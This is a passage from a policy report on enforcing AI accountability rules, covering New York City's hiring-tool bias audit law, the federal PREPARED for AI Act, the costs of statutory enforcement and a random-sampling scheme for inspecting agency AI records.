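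For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They searched each employer's website and job listings for up to half an hour, as an applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of jobs.

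The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have audited a tool and hidden or withheld the results. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance," because an outsider can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, so the law changed at least one employer's behavior.

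The published results may also be more favorable than is typical. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a reason to hide bad results, because evidence of discrimination could lead to a lawsuit far more expensive than the maximum penalty, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

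Outsiders also struggled to check whether employers repeated their audits every year. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 bias audits published by early November 2024. The city had no central collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the evidence of when the previous audit had taken place. One report vanished before the researchers could verify their data from it, so they excluded it. A federal inventory that agencies can overwrite creates the same difficulty.

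City officials did not do much better, even though they had the power to ask questions. The state comptroller examined the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The comparison does not cover employers that posted no audit.

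The auditors also called the city's 311 help line to complain about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department relied mainly on complaints, so a lack of them was not evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department also did not routinely track the dates of the yearly audits.

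The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better monitoring of the yearly requirement. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look systematically for violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt note that the law allows such proactive enforcement, though the city has rarely used it.

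### A bill to put the checks into law

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill in June 2024 that would have made many of the federal duties statutory. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act*, in the substitute text that Peters offered in committee, would have required agencies to:

- test high-risk AI in a real-world setting before using it;
- review their efforts to reduce its risks at least once a year;
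- explain each system's risk level in the public inventory;
- publish the date of every inventory change, with a log of what changed.

The change log would have worked much like the edit history that the National Taxpayers Union suggests. For example, it would have recorded ICE's deletion of the license plate tool's safeguard answers. The bill would also have required GAO to report every year for five years on whether agencies were classifying their systems correctly. GAO, which has access to the records, would then have had a regular reason to check relabelings.

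An agency would have had to send each waiver to Congress and OMB within 15 days, along with a plan to comply, and then either comply or stop using the system after a year. Under M-25-21, by contrast, a Chief AI Officer can renew a waiver every year indefinitely.

The bill also had weaknesses. It kept the phrase "principal basis" and left out the independent regulatory agencies, which M-25-21 covers. It contained no penalties and gave the public no right to sue.

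The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the PREPARED for AI Act by 8 votes to 3 in July 2024, according to its *Senate Report 118-291* (2024). The Senate placed the bill on its calendar that December, which was the last action on it, according to FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

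### Is legal enforcement worth the cost and delay?

The main advantage of a statute is that OMB couldn't drop its requirements with a new memorandum, as it did with the yearly testing minimum. A statute could also require agencies to keep records that they now have good reasons not to create.

The most obvious objection to the bill is its cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $86 million over five years, but $77 million of that was for two programs for buying and developing new technology. The other $9 million was for policy work and reporting. That is cheap, but it probably doesn't cover much testing. Divided among the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, it is about $4,000 per use per year, which wouldn't pay for many weeks of an expert's time. The office may have assumed that OMB's rules already required agencies to run the tests.

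The burden would also be heavier for agencies with few resources. The Federation of American Scientists warns that these agencies may struggle to build the required safeguards, and that some of them run the tools that most affect poor and marginalized communities. A law that required the same paperwork from every agency could lead them to give up useful software or fill in the forms carelessly.

Delaying a launch also costs money. The rent agency expects its household-scoring software to bring in $920,000 a year after costs, so each month spent waiting for permission would cost it about $77,000. The agency already has to test the software and write an impact assessment before launch, so publishing the test date and version number afterward would add almost no delay. Requiring an outsider's approval before launch could add months, so it makes sense only for systems that can do serious harm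 before anyone notices, such as software that helps decide whom to detain.

New York's experience is a reason not to rely on penalties alone. The city had a law, daily fines and an enforcement department, but still missed most of the problems that the comptroller's staff found in public documents. Fines would work even less well against federal agencies, because one part of the government would be paying another. A better sanction would be a deadline after which an agency must stop using a system, provided that someone outside the agency checks that it has stopped.

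Inspectors would not have to check every system. Suppose inspectors general and GAO together drew 20 of 400 high-impact systems at random each year and compared the test reports, dates and version numbers with the live systems. An agency with false or missing records for ten systems would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting caught in the first year. After three years, the chance would be 78 percent, and the inspectors would have checked only 60 sets of records. They could start with systems that had recently lost the high-impact label.
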